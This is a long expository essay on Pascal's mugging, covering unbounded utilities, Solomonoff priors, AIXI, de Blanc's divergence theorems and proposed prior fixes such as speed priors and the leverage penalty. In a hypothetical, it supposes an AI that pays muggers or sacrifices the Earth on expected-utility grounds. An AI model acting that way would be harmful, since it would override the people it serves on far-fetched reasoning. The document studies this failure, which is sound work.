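# Pascal's mugging and artificial agents: unbounded utilities, design responses and the behavior of language models

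## Expected-utility agents and the mugger's offer

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. A stranger demands a small sum and backs the demand with a wildly improbable claim, whose stakes are so large that an agent that multiplies probability by value will pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, named the problem in 2007 after the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs whatever a person might give up by believing in God. *Pascal's mugging*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's post, describes the mugging as a finite analogue of that wager, since the chance is still small but the stakes are no longer infinite. Hardly anyone thinks the agent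 should pay, but it is hard to say which step of its reasoning is wrong, and the answer matters to anyone who would build a machine that reasons this way.

### Probability, utility and priors

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an agent expects something. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. An expected-utility maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility.

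The essay *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a small everyday case. Someone offers a toss of a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, accepting is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 and declining is worth 0, so the agent accepts. The rule does well in ordinary life. An agent that follows it stays out of casinos, and over many such tosses its winnings will settle close to a dollar a toss. (That last defence does not stretch to a gamble that pays off once in more tries than anyone will ever make.)

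How an expected-utility agent responds to the mugger depends largely on whether its utilities have an upper limit. If an agent values n happy days at n, its utility function is unbounded, because enough happy days can exceed any given value. If it instead values n happy days at n/(n + 10,000), its utility function is bounded, because the value never reaches 1, even though more days are always better.

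The agent also needs a prior, the set of probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. Evidence then raises some of these probabilities and lowers others. For coins and weather, an agent can use past frequencies, but nobody has frequencies for the claim that our universe is a simulation. One general approach turns Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into a formula using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a billion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas the record of a billion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

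The Solomonoff prior, named after Ray Solomonoff, gives each computable hypothesis a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest program. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) writes this weight as 2^-K, where K is the complexity. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify starts at 2^-20, or about one in a million. To raise it to even odds, the agent needs evidence that is about a million times likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Ordinary observations can provide evidence this strong. Anyone who watches 20 coin tosses ends up believing in a sequence that had a prior probability of about one in a million. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that every hypothesis consistent with the observations keeps a positive weight, however far-fetched it is.

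AIXI combines this prior with a rule for choosing actions. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by combining Solomonoff's theory of prediction with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity and its fit with what the agent has seen, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Both the prior and the agent are incomputable, as *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) points out, so engineers can only approximate them. AIXI remains a theoretical ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, puts "Universal AI" at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

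Hutter's agent collects rewards, but *Value Under Ignorance* replaces the rewards with a general utility function. This requires care even without a mugger. The paper describes a utility function for which no policy is best, because the agent should take a particular action at some point but always does better by waiting one more step.

### Five dollars and 3^^^^3 lives

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The phrase refers to the simulated world in the film *The Matrix*. The stranger is claiming, in effect, that our universe is a computation, that he can contact whoever runs it, and that the computer can simulate any finite number of extra people.

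Yudkowsky wrote the number in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation, with carets for arrows. One caret is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two carets repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three carets repeat the two-caret operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, 7,625,597,484,987 layers high. Four carets can be explained with a sequence that starts at 3, in which each later number is the value of a tower of threes with as many layers as the previous number. The third number in this sequence is 3^^^3, and the number in the threat, 3^^^^3, is the one at position 3^^^3.

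The mugger's story is, however, very improbable. A formal description of a universe with an outside operator, who has inserted a talking agent into ours and stays in touch with him, takes far more bits than the English phrase suggests, and each bit halves the probability. Yudkowsky illustrated the resulting probability as a decimal point, then as many zeros as the Bible has characters, then a 1, which is roughly 10^-4,000,000.

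The expected number of deaths is the mugger's number, 3^^^^3, multiplied by the probability of 10^-4,000,000. Even the much smaller number 3^^4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by 10^-4,000,000 removes four million of them, which still leaves about 3.6 trillion. The same multiplication removes a far smaller share of the digits of 3^^^^3, so the expected number of deaths is still approximately 3^^^^3.

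Strictly, the agent has to compare two actions. Let q be the probability that the people die if it refuses, r the probability that they die if it pays, N the number of people, and c the value of five dollars measured in lives. Paying has the higher expected utility when

(q − r) × N > c.

If N is 3^^^^3, a gap between q and r of 10^-4,000,000 is more than enough to satisfy the inequality. The inequality assumes that each further life counts as much as the one before, which makes the utility function unbounded. The agent's evidence about the stranger also has almost no effect on the result, because it enters only through q and r, and N is large enough to outweigh both.

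### Why the victim is a machine

Yudkowsky's worry in the post was about an AI that ran on some workable approximation of Solomonoff's method, calculated complexities and probabilities in earnest, and acted on the result. A person who hears the threat laughs it off and plans for the overwhelmingly likely case, in which the stranger is after easy money. The person can check the calculation against something else, but a program can do so only if somebody wrote the check into it. Yudkowsky wrote, "An AI is its code", and contrasted it with a human servant, who receives instructions and can set aside the foolish ones. Such an AI would pay the mugger if it calculated that paying had the higher expected utility. By the same calculation, it could give up the Earth for a slightly better chance of saving 3^^^^3 people, since eight billion lives are negligible beside such a number.

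Yudkowsky then applied the argument to himself. He was more certain that he would not pay than he was of any theory of rationality that told him to, so he concluded that his own mind did not work in the way he had just described. He listed some possible explanations: an instinct to resist arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans that lose in the most probable world, and a habit of ignoring very small probabilities. He also considered a penalty on hypotheses that need a great deal of computation, but doubted that such hypotheses are less likely. The post offers no solution. He had discussed a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006 with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc. De Blanc later proved that expected utility is undefined for a broad class of expected-utility agents.

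One reader objected in the comments that no such AI could do any harm, because it would sit idle while it worked through every hypothesis as complex as the mugger's. The objection is fair against AIXI, which no computer can run, but weaker against an approximation. A machine with limited time has to choose which hypotheses to examine, and it is more likely to examine one that a stranger has described to it.

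### Exploitation and domination

The mugger story combines two dangers that need different treatment. The first is exploitation, in which someone makes a claim to the agent in order to get something from it. The claimant chooses how much to say is at stake, and can raise the figure if the first one doesn't work. The mugger asks for only five dollars, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger could instead ask the agent to spread a new cult or help bomb some buildings, and could repeat the offer until the agent has nothing left.

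Domination occurs without a claimant, because an agent that rules out no computable hypothesis will find some on which an ordinary act, such as typing a particular string of letters, decides the fate of 3^^^^3 people. One commenter on the 2007 post observed that you can "pascal-mug yourself" by wondering whether such a hypothesis is true. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky regretted not having made clear the first time that the problem was "general to situations beyond the Mugger". He described an agent whose every decision depends on hypotheses with probabilities of 2^-100 or less, on which its slightest action affects 3^^4 people. Even less probable hypotheses, on which it affects 3^^5 people, count for more in its decisions.

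An exploited agent does what some person wants, while a dominated agent may do something that no person wants or could have predicted, such as searching endlessly for a way out of a simulation it has no particular reason to believe in. A firm policy of never paying people who make threats, or a filter on incoming messages, would keep the agent from handing over the five dollars, but neither would stop it from acting on a hypothesis it thought of by itself. Changing the prior or the utility function can address both problems, but it also alters how the agent reasons about everything else.

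A bad prior can control AIXI's behavior even when nobody has made a threat. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, under which AIXI starts with a strong belief that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it follows that policy. This is not Pascal's mugging, because the belief is strong and the reward is ordinary. In Pascal's mugging, a weak belief can control the agent's behavior if the stakes are large enough.

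### Bostrom's negotiated payoff

Most philosophers learned of the problem from a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009). In it, a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal declines this offer and then one of ten times the contents, though he admits there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger will keep his word. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that the mugger is much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

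It is a good answer, but the mugger gets round it by claiming magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of utility. This Pascal has an unbounded utility function that counts happy days, so 2,000 days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He puts the chance that the mugger both has the powers and will use them to honour any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this figure. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the deal exactly even. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 days in exchange for one.

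Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the name, but Bostrom's dialogue works differently. It has no Solomonoff prior and no computer, and Pascal reports how confident he feels. Bostrom's mugger offers a reward, whereas Yudkowsky's stranger made a threat, and the mugger sets the payoff after hearing Pascal's probability. Pascal can therefore escape by refusing to quote odds on "any promise" before he knows what the promise is. Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue the dialogue in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, where Pascal compares the exchange to a contest over who can say the higher number, which whoever speaks second will always win. The agent in Yudkowsky's 2007 scenario lacks this escape because the stranger states his number first. The agent can lower its probability in response, but its prior does not let it go nearly low enough to offset that number.

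Yudkowsky thought that Bostrom's sum was too small to show the difficulty. A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, and he was willing to put the chance that a random person runs the universe below one in 10^18. On a Solomonoff prior, 60 bits of complexity are enough to make a hypothesis that improbable. He argued in *Pascal's Muggle* that the payoff needs at least two exponentiations, on the scale of 10^(10^100), to outweigh a penalty that grows exponentially with complexity. The criticism is right about Solomonoff's prior but applies less well to Bostrom's version, in which Pascal has no such prior and has already committed himself to a figure. Yudkowsky also complained that people had come to use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes, although the term requires a tiny probability as well.

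### Whether the cases cancel

Readers of the 2007 post soon raised a common objection, that the mugger might instead kill the people if he gets the money and spare them if he does not. If that is as likely as the story he tells, then q equals r, the huge terms cancel, and the agent should keep its five dollars. One commenter compared the threat to the idea that typing QWERTYUIOP might bring disaster on some world outside ours. Typing it might equally prevent a disaster, so nobody hesitates to type it.

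The same move has long been made against Pascal's original wager. For every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who rewards disbelief, and the infinite rewards seem to cancel because they are all the same size. Yudkowsky replied that finite quantities don't cancel so easily, since there is no reason for the computed probabilities of two different hypotheses to be exactly equal. Suppose that the shortest program for "he kills them if refused" is 1,000 bits long and the shortest program for the reverse is 1,001. Their weights then differ by 2^-1001, and that times 3^^^^3 is still effectively 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky considered a much smaller gap, 2 to the minus googolplex (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)), with the same result. To bring the stakes below five dollars, the two probabilities would have to agree to within about one part in 3^^^^3.

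There is also some reason to expect a gap in the mugger's favour, because he said he would do it and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Several commenters doubted that this applies to beings from outside the universe, or to anyone with such an obvious motive to lie. But the doubt would have to leave the statement with no value at all as evidence, and a weak reason for doubt cannot do that. A gap in the other direction would not help either. An agent that found refusal very slightly safer for the 3^^^^3 people would reach the sensible answer only by accident, since it would also let the Earth burn rather than pay.

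Hiller and Hasan give the most careful form of the objection, which they call the "many muggers" response. They argue that the mugger draws attention to one remote possibility that favors paying and leaves out others that favor refusing. For instance, a second stranger might give Pascal the same 1,000 quadrillion days because he turned the first one down. If each far-fetched benefit of paying has an equally probable and equally large counterpart among the benefits of refusing, Pascal may ignore both sets and decide on ordinary grounds. They add that the demand itself is evidence against the mugger's claim, since a being with such powers would have little reason to want a wallet.

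The point about the wallet is sound, but it lowers the probability that the mugger has any powers, and so lowers q and r together, whereas the decision depends on the difference between them. The pairing of possibilities does bear on that difference, and for a human being it is persuasive. Pascal cannot tell which of two absurd stories is likelier, so it is reasonable for him to treat them as equally likely. Hiller and Hasan allow that some of these possibilities may be more probable than others "in some objective sense", and that if the totals really did differ he should perhaps accept. An agent with a Solomonoff prior is in that position. Its prior gives each story a definite weight, and it is not justified in treating two weights as equal just because both are tiny. The objection therefore works for people who reason by rough symmetry, but not for the machine that Yudkowsky had in mind.

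It does, however, make the mugger's success less certain than the story suggests. His words change q − r by a very small amount, which determines the agent's choice only if the agent's other suspicions about 3^^^^3 lives already cancelled out to within an even smaller amount. Otherwise, a hypothesis that nobody mentioned determines the choice, and the mugger may not get his five dollars.

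## How complexity-based priors let payoffs outgrow probabilities

A Solomonoff prior gives positive weight to infinitely many hypotheses with enormous stakes that no mugger has mentioned. Each extra bit in a program halves the weight of its hypothesis but can multiply the number of lives at stake by a million or far more. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky blamed the problem on this mismatch between how fast a program's utility can grow and how fast its prior probability shrinks. The consequences are worse than he described, because expected utility has no finite value for a broad class of agents that use such priors.

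### What a few more bits can buy

The rates are easiest to see in a real programming language whose programs have exact lengths in bits. The lambda calculus works well because it has no built-in numbers or other features, so a short program can't produce a large number just by using a symbol that already stands for one. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the program with the longest known output at each length. The table below shows five of these programs. Its last column gives the number each program produces times 2^-length, treating the number as a count of lives and the program as the whole hypothesis.

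| Program length | Number it produces | Number × 2^-length |
|---|---|---|
| 34 bits | 65,536 | about 0.000004 |
| 35 bits | 3^^3, or 7,625,597,484,987 | about 222 |
| 36 bits | 2^256, about 10^77 | about 10^66 |
| 38 bits | 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits | a number with 19,717 digits |
| 39 bits | 3^^4, which has about 3.6 trillion digits | still about 3.6 trillion digits |

Between the first row and the last, the weight falls by a factor of 32, while the number grows from 65,536 to a tower of four threes. (There is no row for 37 bits because the best program of that length outputs only two bits more than the 35-bit one.) One 44-bit program, with a weight of about one in 18 trillion, has an output more than 3^^^^3 bits long, which puts it past the mugger's figure.

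A real hypothesis also has to describe a world in which somebody can save or kill that many people. If this description takes a billion bits, it removes about 301 million digits from every entry in the last column. The first four entries become negligible, but the fifth still has about 3.6 trillion digits. The description adds the same billion bits however large the number is, so the mugger can offset it by choosing a number that takes a few more bits to specify.

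A stricter form of Occam's razor only delays the point at which payoffs outgrow probabilities. Suppose a program of n bits had a prior weight of 2^-(2^n), so that each extra bit squared the weight instead of halving it. A 39-bit program would then have a weight of 2^-549,755,813,888. Multiplying 3^^4 by that weight removes about 165 billion of its digits and leaves about 3.5 trillion.

### Busy Beaver functions

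The rule could be made stricter still, but to tell whether any version would be strict enough, we need a function that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó worked with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape and have a fixed number of internal states. *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) defines the Busy Beaver number BB(n) as the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before it halts, starting on a blank tape. Machines that run forever don't count.

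The first five values, according to Quanta Magazine (2025), are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870, and a team made up mostly of amateur mathematicians settled the fifth only in 2024. The sixth is larger than 2^^(2^^(2^^10)), where 2^^n is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The table above comes from the lambda calculus version of the same problem, which limits a program's size in bits instead of states and measures the length of its output instead of its running time.

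Tromp describes Busy Beaver functions as a kind of inverse of Kolmogorov complexity, because they give the largest object that a program of a given length can produce. They therefore measure how fast payoffs can grow as a complexity-based prior shrinks.

No computable function grows as fast as the maximum output length for programs of a given length. The proof on BusyBeaverWiki works by contradiction. Suppose that a 1,000-bit program could calculate this maximum for every program length. Making it calculate the value for length n² takes 5n + 26 more bits. For n = 35, the whole program has 1,201 bits and produces the value for length 1,225. Writing out that value takes more bits than any 1,225-bit program can output. But a 1,201-bit program can't output more than every 1,225-bit program, because 24 extra bits are always enough to make its output slightly longer. If the supposed program had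 a million bits, the contradiction would come at a larger n, since n² eventually exceeds 5n plus any constant.

This settles the matter of strictness. If a computer can calculate how fast a prior falls with program length, then some payoffs outgrow it.

### De Blanc's two theorems

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, applied this to an agent that faces an unknown function that takes in one number and gives back another. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. It gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the outputs so far, and its utility depends on the next output. The probabilities also have a computable lower bound. De Blanc proved that, for a computable utility function, the sums that define expected utilities converge to a finite value if and only if the utility function is bounded.

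If utility is bounded, expected utility is too, since an average of values between −100 and 100 must also lie between −100 and 100. To show that expected utility fails to converge when utility is unbounded, he constructed functions that agree with every output so far and then return numbers whose utility grows at a Busy Beaver rate.

A box that always gives the same answer to the same input is a very simple model of the world. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) instead considers agents like AIXI, which alternate endlessly between acting and receiving a perception. Here an environment is a rule that takes all the agent's actions so far and returns the next perception. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened. Together they determine an infinite sequence of perceptions, and the utility function assigns a number to that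 sequence.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the agent's probabilities. First, the agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, and possibly to some uncomputable ones. Second, some program can take the code of any computable environment and return a positive number no larger than the agent's probability for it. The probabilities themselves need not be computable, so the theorem can cover Solomonoff's prior, which is uncomputable. An environment with a program of n bits has a weight of at least 2^-n under that prior, so counting the bits gives the required lower bound.

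There are also two assumptions about utility. It depends only on the agent's perceptions, and it is "computably unbounded from above". This means that some program can examine a finite run of perceptions, certify that every continuation of it has at least a certain utility, and certify values above any limit one cares to name. The runs must begin with what the agent has already perceived. An agent that values the next number on its screen at exactly that number meets the condition. (If only finitely many perceptions are possible at each step, a computable utility function is automatically bounded.)

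Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. It is undefined if the utility function is also computably unbounded from below.

### How the 2009 proof works

The first ingredient is a computer search through finite sequences of perceptions that continue the agent's history. Given a target utility, say a million, the computer searches until it finds a sequence with a certified utility of at least that much. The certifying program may run forever on some sequences, so the computer alternates between them, running the program on each for a few steps at a time.

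De Blanc converts any program that prints a number g into an environment that first repeats everything the agent has actually observed. The environment then runs the program, uses g as the target of the search, and shows the agent the perceptions that the search finds. The agent's actions don't affect these perceptions, so it gets a utility of at least g under any policy. A computer can carry out this conversion for every program in a numbered list.

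Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs in the list prints. B is a Busy Beaver function, with position in the list in place of length. The program that prints B(j) yields an environment with a utility of at least B(j), and the remaining question is how improbable that environment can be. A computer can calculate the lower bound on probability for each of the first j conversions and take the smallest, which is 1/R(j) for some number R(j). (R(j) may need rounding up to a whole number.) Since R is a computable function, B(j) is at least as large as R(j) for infinitely many values of j. Whenever it is,

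utility × probability ≥ B(j) × 1/R(j) ≥ 1.

The expected utility is thus a sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it cannot converge to a finite value. The same argument works for any larger number. For example, a billion times R(j) is also computable, so infinitely many terms are at least a billion.

Evidence does not count against these environments, because each one has the agent's whole history copied into it. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by the probability it assigned to the data, then divides by the overall probability of the data. These environments assigned the data a probability of 1, so their probabilities can only rise. If the agent's history had a prior probability of 2^-1000, each environment is now 2^1000 times as probable as it was initially. Any ordinary theory that predicted the history with certainty has gained by the same factor, so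 the agent still overwhelmingly expects an ordinary tomorrow. But the improbable environments can still dominate the expected-utility sum.

### An agent without a ranking

An expected-utility maximizer chooses by comparing the expected utilities of its policies, which the theorem makes impossible. If every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity, then paying the mugger, refusing him and destroying its own sensors all rank equally.

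If utility is unbounded in both directions, there is not even a tie, because the good outcomes contribute plus infinity, the bad ones contribute minus infinity, and the total depends on the order in which they are added. For example, if a sum has endlessly many +1s and −1s and they alternate, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The total grows without limit if two +1s are added for every −1, and falls without limit if two −1s are added for every +1. Hypotheses have no natural order that would make one of these totals correct.

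The difference in expected utility between paying and refusing is also undefined. The environments in the proof give the same utility whatever the agent does, so they would cancel out of the difference. But the same construction also yields environments that deliver the high-utility perceptions only if the agent pays, and others that deliver them only if it refuses. Their contributions to the difference grow just as fast, in opposite directions.

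An agent that gives Yudkowsky's stranger five dollars can still rank its options, even if the ranking is foolish, and a designer could predict its choice from that ranking. An agent to which de Blanc's theorem applies is worse off because it has no ranking of policies, even before a stranger turns up. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* requires a continuous utility function to avoid a milder problem, where every policy has a value but there is no highest value.

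### Cutting the sum off early

A real machine adds up only finitely many terms of an infinite series. It stops perhaps at a certain program length or when its time runs out, so it always gets a finite number and always takes some action.

The following example shows what it would do, leaving out the billion bits of description and treating five dollars as worth one life. Under one hypothesis, whose program is 35 bits long, paying saves 3^^3 lives. Under a second, at 36 bits, refusing saves 2^256 lives. Under a third, at 38 bits, paying saves 2^65,536 lives. A machine that considers only programs of up to 34 bits keeps its money. With a limit of 35 bits it pays, because it expects to save 222 lives for five dollars. With a limit of 36 bits it refuses, and with a limit of 38 bits it pays again. Each hypothesis adds more expected lives than all the shorter ones combined, so the last one included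 determines the choice.

Engineers rely on approximations that improve with more computing power, such as weather models, which are usually more accurate on a finer grid. A divergent sum has no value to approximate, so a machine with twice the computing power might reverse every decision of its predecessor without being more accurate. The choice of programming language would matter too. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists normally treat as harmless, but a few bits can determine which enormous number falls just inside the cutoff.

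A program may also have an unintended cutoff. Tromp notes that the largest finite value in the standard 64-bit floating-point format is about 1.8 × 10^308. The format can hold 2^256, but ordinary hardware stores 2^65,536 as "infinity", which remains infinity when multiplied by any positive weight. If one hypothesis contributes plus infinity and another minus infinity, the total is the special value "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value returns false, so the machine would do whatever its code does when no option wins.

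A low cutoff can produce sensible behavior, as with the machine that stops at 34 bits. But its designer would have to justify stopping there, because the theory provides no basis for a cutoff and, in this example, moving it by one bit would cost the machine its five dollars.

### How far the result reaches

De Blanc ended the 2009 paper with four ways to keep expected utility from diverging. He thought the simplest might be a bounded utility function, which guarantees this. The others are an uncomputable utility function, a utility function that depends on more than perceptions, and a smaller set of hypotheses.

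His example of an uncomputable utility function sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. He says that the expected value of this unbounded utility is finite. That is true for the prior he uses as an illustration, which halves with each step down a numbered list of programs, but not for the Solomonoff prior, which halves only with each extra bit of program length. Under the Solomonoff prior, the total weight of all sequences of complexity n can shrink only slightly faster than 1/n. Multiplied by a utility of n, these weights add up to infinity, even though the theorem doesn't cover this utility function. Even when an uncomputable utility function has a finite expected value, nobody could program an agent to calculate the function.

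Giving up the assumption about perceptions looks more promising. De Blanc thought it was perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, and compared it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends and not about the family and friends themselves. Hardly anyone has preferences like that, so a proof about them may not tell us much about an agent that cares how many people are alive and well.

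The doubt is fair to the proof as it stands, but the divergence doesn't seem to need the assumption. An undated draft, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, reaches the same conclusion for an agent that counts happy lives, whether or not it ever perceives them. It describes a universe that runs as a computer program. All the agent's past observations are written into the code, after which the program simulates one long happy human life m^^^m times. The code has a fixed length C, plus about log m bits to specify m, so its weight is roughly 2^-C/m. Going from m = 3 to m = 4 reduces the weight by a quarter and raises the number of lives from 3^^^3 to 4^^^4. The sum of m^^^m/m over all m diverges, whatever C is. (A code that marks where m ends needs slightly more than log m bits, which makes no difference at this scale.)

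One weakness of the argument is that it treats the universe as a program with a "real" part and a workspace that doesn't count, which the draft says may be a weird metaphysical claim. It also assumes that repeating an identical life is worth as much as living it the first time, which someone who sees no value in repetition can reject. The draft proposes searching instead for universes that provably have high utility, but leaves that step unfinished. Still, its calculation requires only that a short program can specify outcomes of unlimited value, and this holds for most unbounded utility functions anyone would want to give a machine.

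The St. Petersburg game gives the same result more simply. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each toss. A prize of 2 has a probability of 1/2, a prize of 4 has a probability of 1/4, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. A commenter on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a LessWrong post, explained how to build such a game for any unbounded computable utility function, using a program that draws a target utility at random and then searches for an outcome at least that good. A prior that includes environments that involve chance gives this program positive weight, and that one hypothesis is enough to make expected utility diverge. In de Blanc's setting, environments are deterministic, so each has a finite utility, and he needs infinitely many of them with payoffs that grow at a Busy Beaver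 rate.

The post's own argument doesn't assume computability, perceptions or even a utility function. It starts with an ordinary outcome, X0, and an endless series of better ones, X1, X2, X4 and so on. For each outcome in the list, the agent prefers a coin toss between the next outcome and X0 to having that outcome for certain. The post also assumes dominance, the principle that a gamble gets better if every prize in it is replaced by something better. In one such gamble, the chance of X0 is 1/2, of X1 1/4, of X2 1/8, of X4 1/16, and so on. Every prize improves if X0 is replaced with a toss between X0 and X1, X1 with a toss between X0 and X2, and so on down the list. But the chance of X0 is now 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which is still 1/2. The chance of X1 is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the other chances are also unchanged. The new gamble is therefore identical to the old one, yet dominance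 requires the agent to prefer it.

An agent can avoid this problem by having bounded preferences or by rejecting dominance for gambles with infinitely many prizes. Another commenter on the post preferred to restrict the gambles, and argued that unbounded utilities are harmless as long as extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help an agent with a Solomonoff prior, which doesn't make such events unlikely enough.

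De Blanc's last possible solution is to use a smaller set of hypotheses, which would change the prior directly. If the agent considered only programs that finish within some computable time limit, payoffs could grow no faster than some computable function, and a steep enough prior would offset them. But the excluded environments would have a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule, so an agent in one of them could never learn that it was there.

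The proof also depends on the computable lower bound on probabilities, which his list does not mention. A program must be able to calculate that bound from an environment's code, without knowing what the environment will deliver or whether its code will ever finish running. A prior that depends only on the length of the code meets this requirement, but one that also reduces a hypothesis's probability in proportion to its stakes does not. A computable positive lower bound for such a prior would give a computable limit on how fast the stakes grow, and stakes that grow like a Busy Beaver function have no such limit. The theorem therefore does not apply to such priors.

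## Changing the prior so that huge stakes count as less likely

De Blanc's theorems do not cover a prior that makes a hypothesis less likely for having higher stakes as well as for being longer, so several people have tried to find a good one. Their proposals lower a hypothesis's probability according to the computing time it needs, the influence it gives the agent, or the size of the number a speaker names. Each proposal changes only the agent's beliefs, keeping an unbounded utility function and the rule of maximizing expected utility.

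### Charging for time and memory

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A short program that simulates 3^^^^3 people one after another pays nothing for its 3^^^^3 or more steps. In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that does charge for them. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant in which a program that runs for t steps has the weight

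2^-length / t.

Doubling a program's running time lowers its prior probability as much as adding one bit to its length. Everything that takes more than t steps to produce provably has a total prior probability of at most 1/t.

Suppose that simulating a person takes at least one step. A program that simulates N people then needs at least N steps, so its weight times N is at most 2^-length, and the mugger gains nothing by raising N. The sum of these products over all programs is also finite, because the values of 2^-length add up to at most 1. Every program that eventually produces its output keeps a nonzero probability, whereas a fixed time limit would give zero to any program that exceeded it.

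The formula may not penalize the mugger's hypothesis, because it counts steps only until the program has printed the agent's observations. A program could print those first and then simulate the victims without losing any weight. To prevent this, a designer would have to count the steps for the whole world that the hypothesis describes, but a universe that runs forever would then have no weight.

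Penalizing memory use is less effective. A machine that simulates N people one at a time can reuse its memory, so it needs room only for one person and a counter of about log N bits. If the prior divides a hypothesis's weight by the memory it uses, the expected stake is roughly N/log N, which still grows with N. To stop this growth, the prior would have to halve the weight with every extra bit of memory.

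In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky called such penalties a hack that solves the problem, but doubted them because of their other implications. A machine needs less memory to show tiny lights on a painted backdrop than to compute real galaxies, so the penalty makes the backdrop more probable. It also favors the theory that the universe is a rough simulation of the agent's own mind, which would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics.

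The strength of this bias depends on how long real physics takes to compute. Dividing by t is equivalent to adding log2 t bits to the program. If the universe took 10^120 steps, the penalty would be about 400 bits, and a painted-sky program would be more probable only if it could describe all its shortcuts in fewer than 400 extra bits. But the known ways of simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers generally take time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. For the 10^80 atoms within range of our telescopes, the penalty would be on the order of 10^80 bits. A program that stored every picture any telescope has ever taken would be far shorter than that. Evidence could not correct the mistake either, since a century of sensory data at a megabit per second comes to only about 3 × 10^15 bits.

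The agent would do well if its world could be computed quickly. Filan and colleagues show that their prior leads to very few errors on a deterministic sequence that some program can produce quickly. In other worlds, the agent would be slow to suspect that it was missing something. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes Schmidhuber's prior as the most conservative of those it compares, because that prior essentially treats the shortest explanation found so far as final.

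The time penalty also makes huge stakes less likely only when they take a long time to compute. A program can print the characters "3^^^^3" in a few steps, so the penalty doesn't protect an agent that values the number its screen displays, in whatever notation.

### The leverage penalty

In the comments on the 2007 post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different penalty, based on the idea that states of the world in which many people get hurt have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky first read this as an arbitrary penalty on people getting hurt. He changed his mind when another commenter, Michael Vassar, said the idea was easy to prove, because 3^^^^3 people can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

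Suppose that a world contains N people whose lives depend on one person's choice. Before an agent knows anything about who it is, its chance of being that person is about 1/N. The hypothesis that the agent holds this power therefore has a prior of

2^-K × 1/N,

where K is the complexity of the world. Yudkowsky called the second factor a leverage penalty. Multiplying by the N lives at stake gives an expected stake of 2^-K, whatever N is. If 2^-K is the 10^-4,000,000 of the original story, the mugger is offering 10^-4,000,000 expected lives for five dollars, and naming a larger number will not improve his offer.

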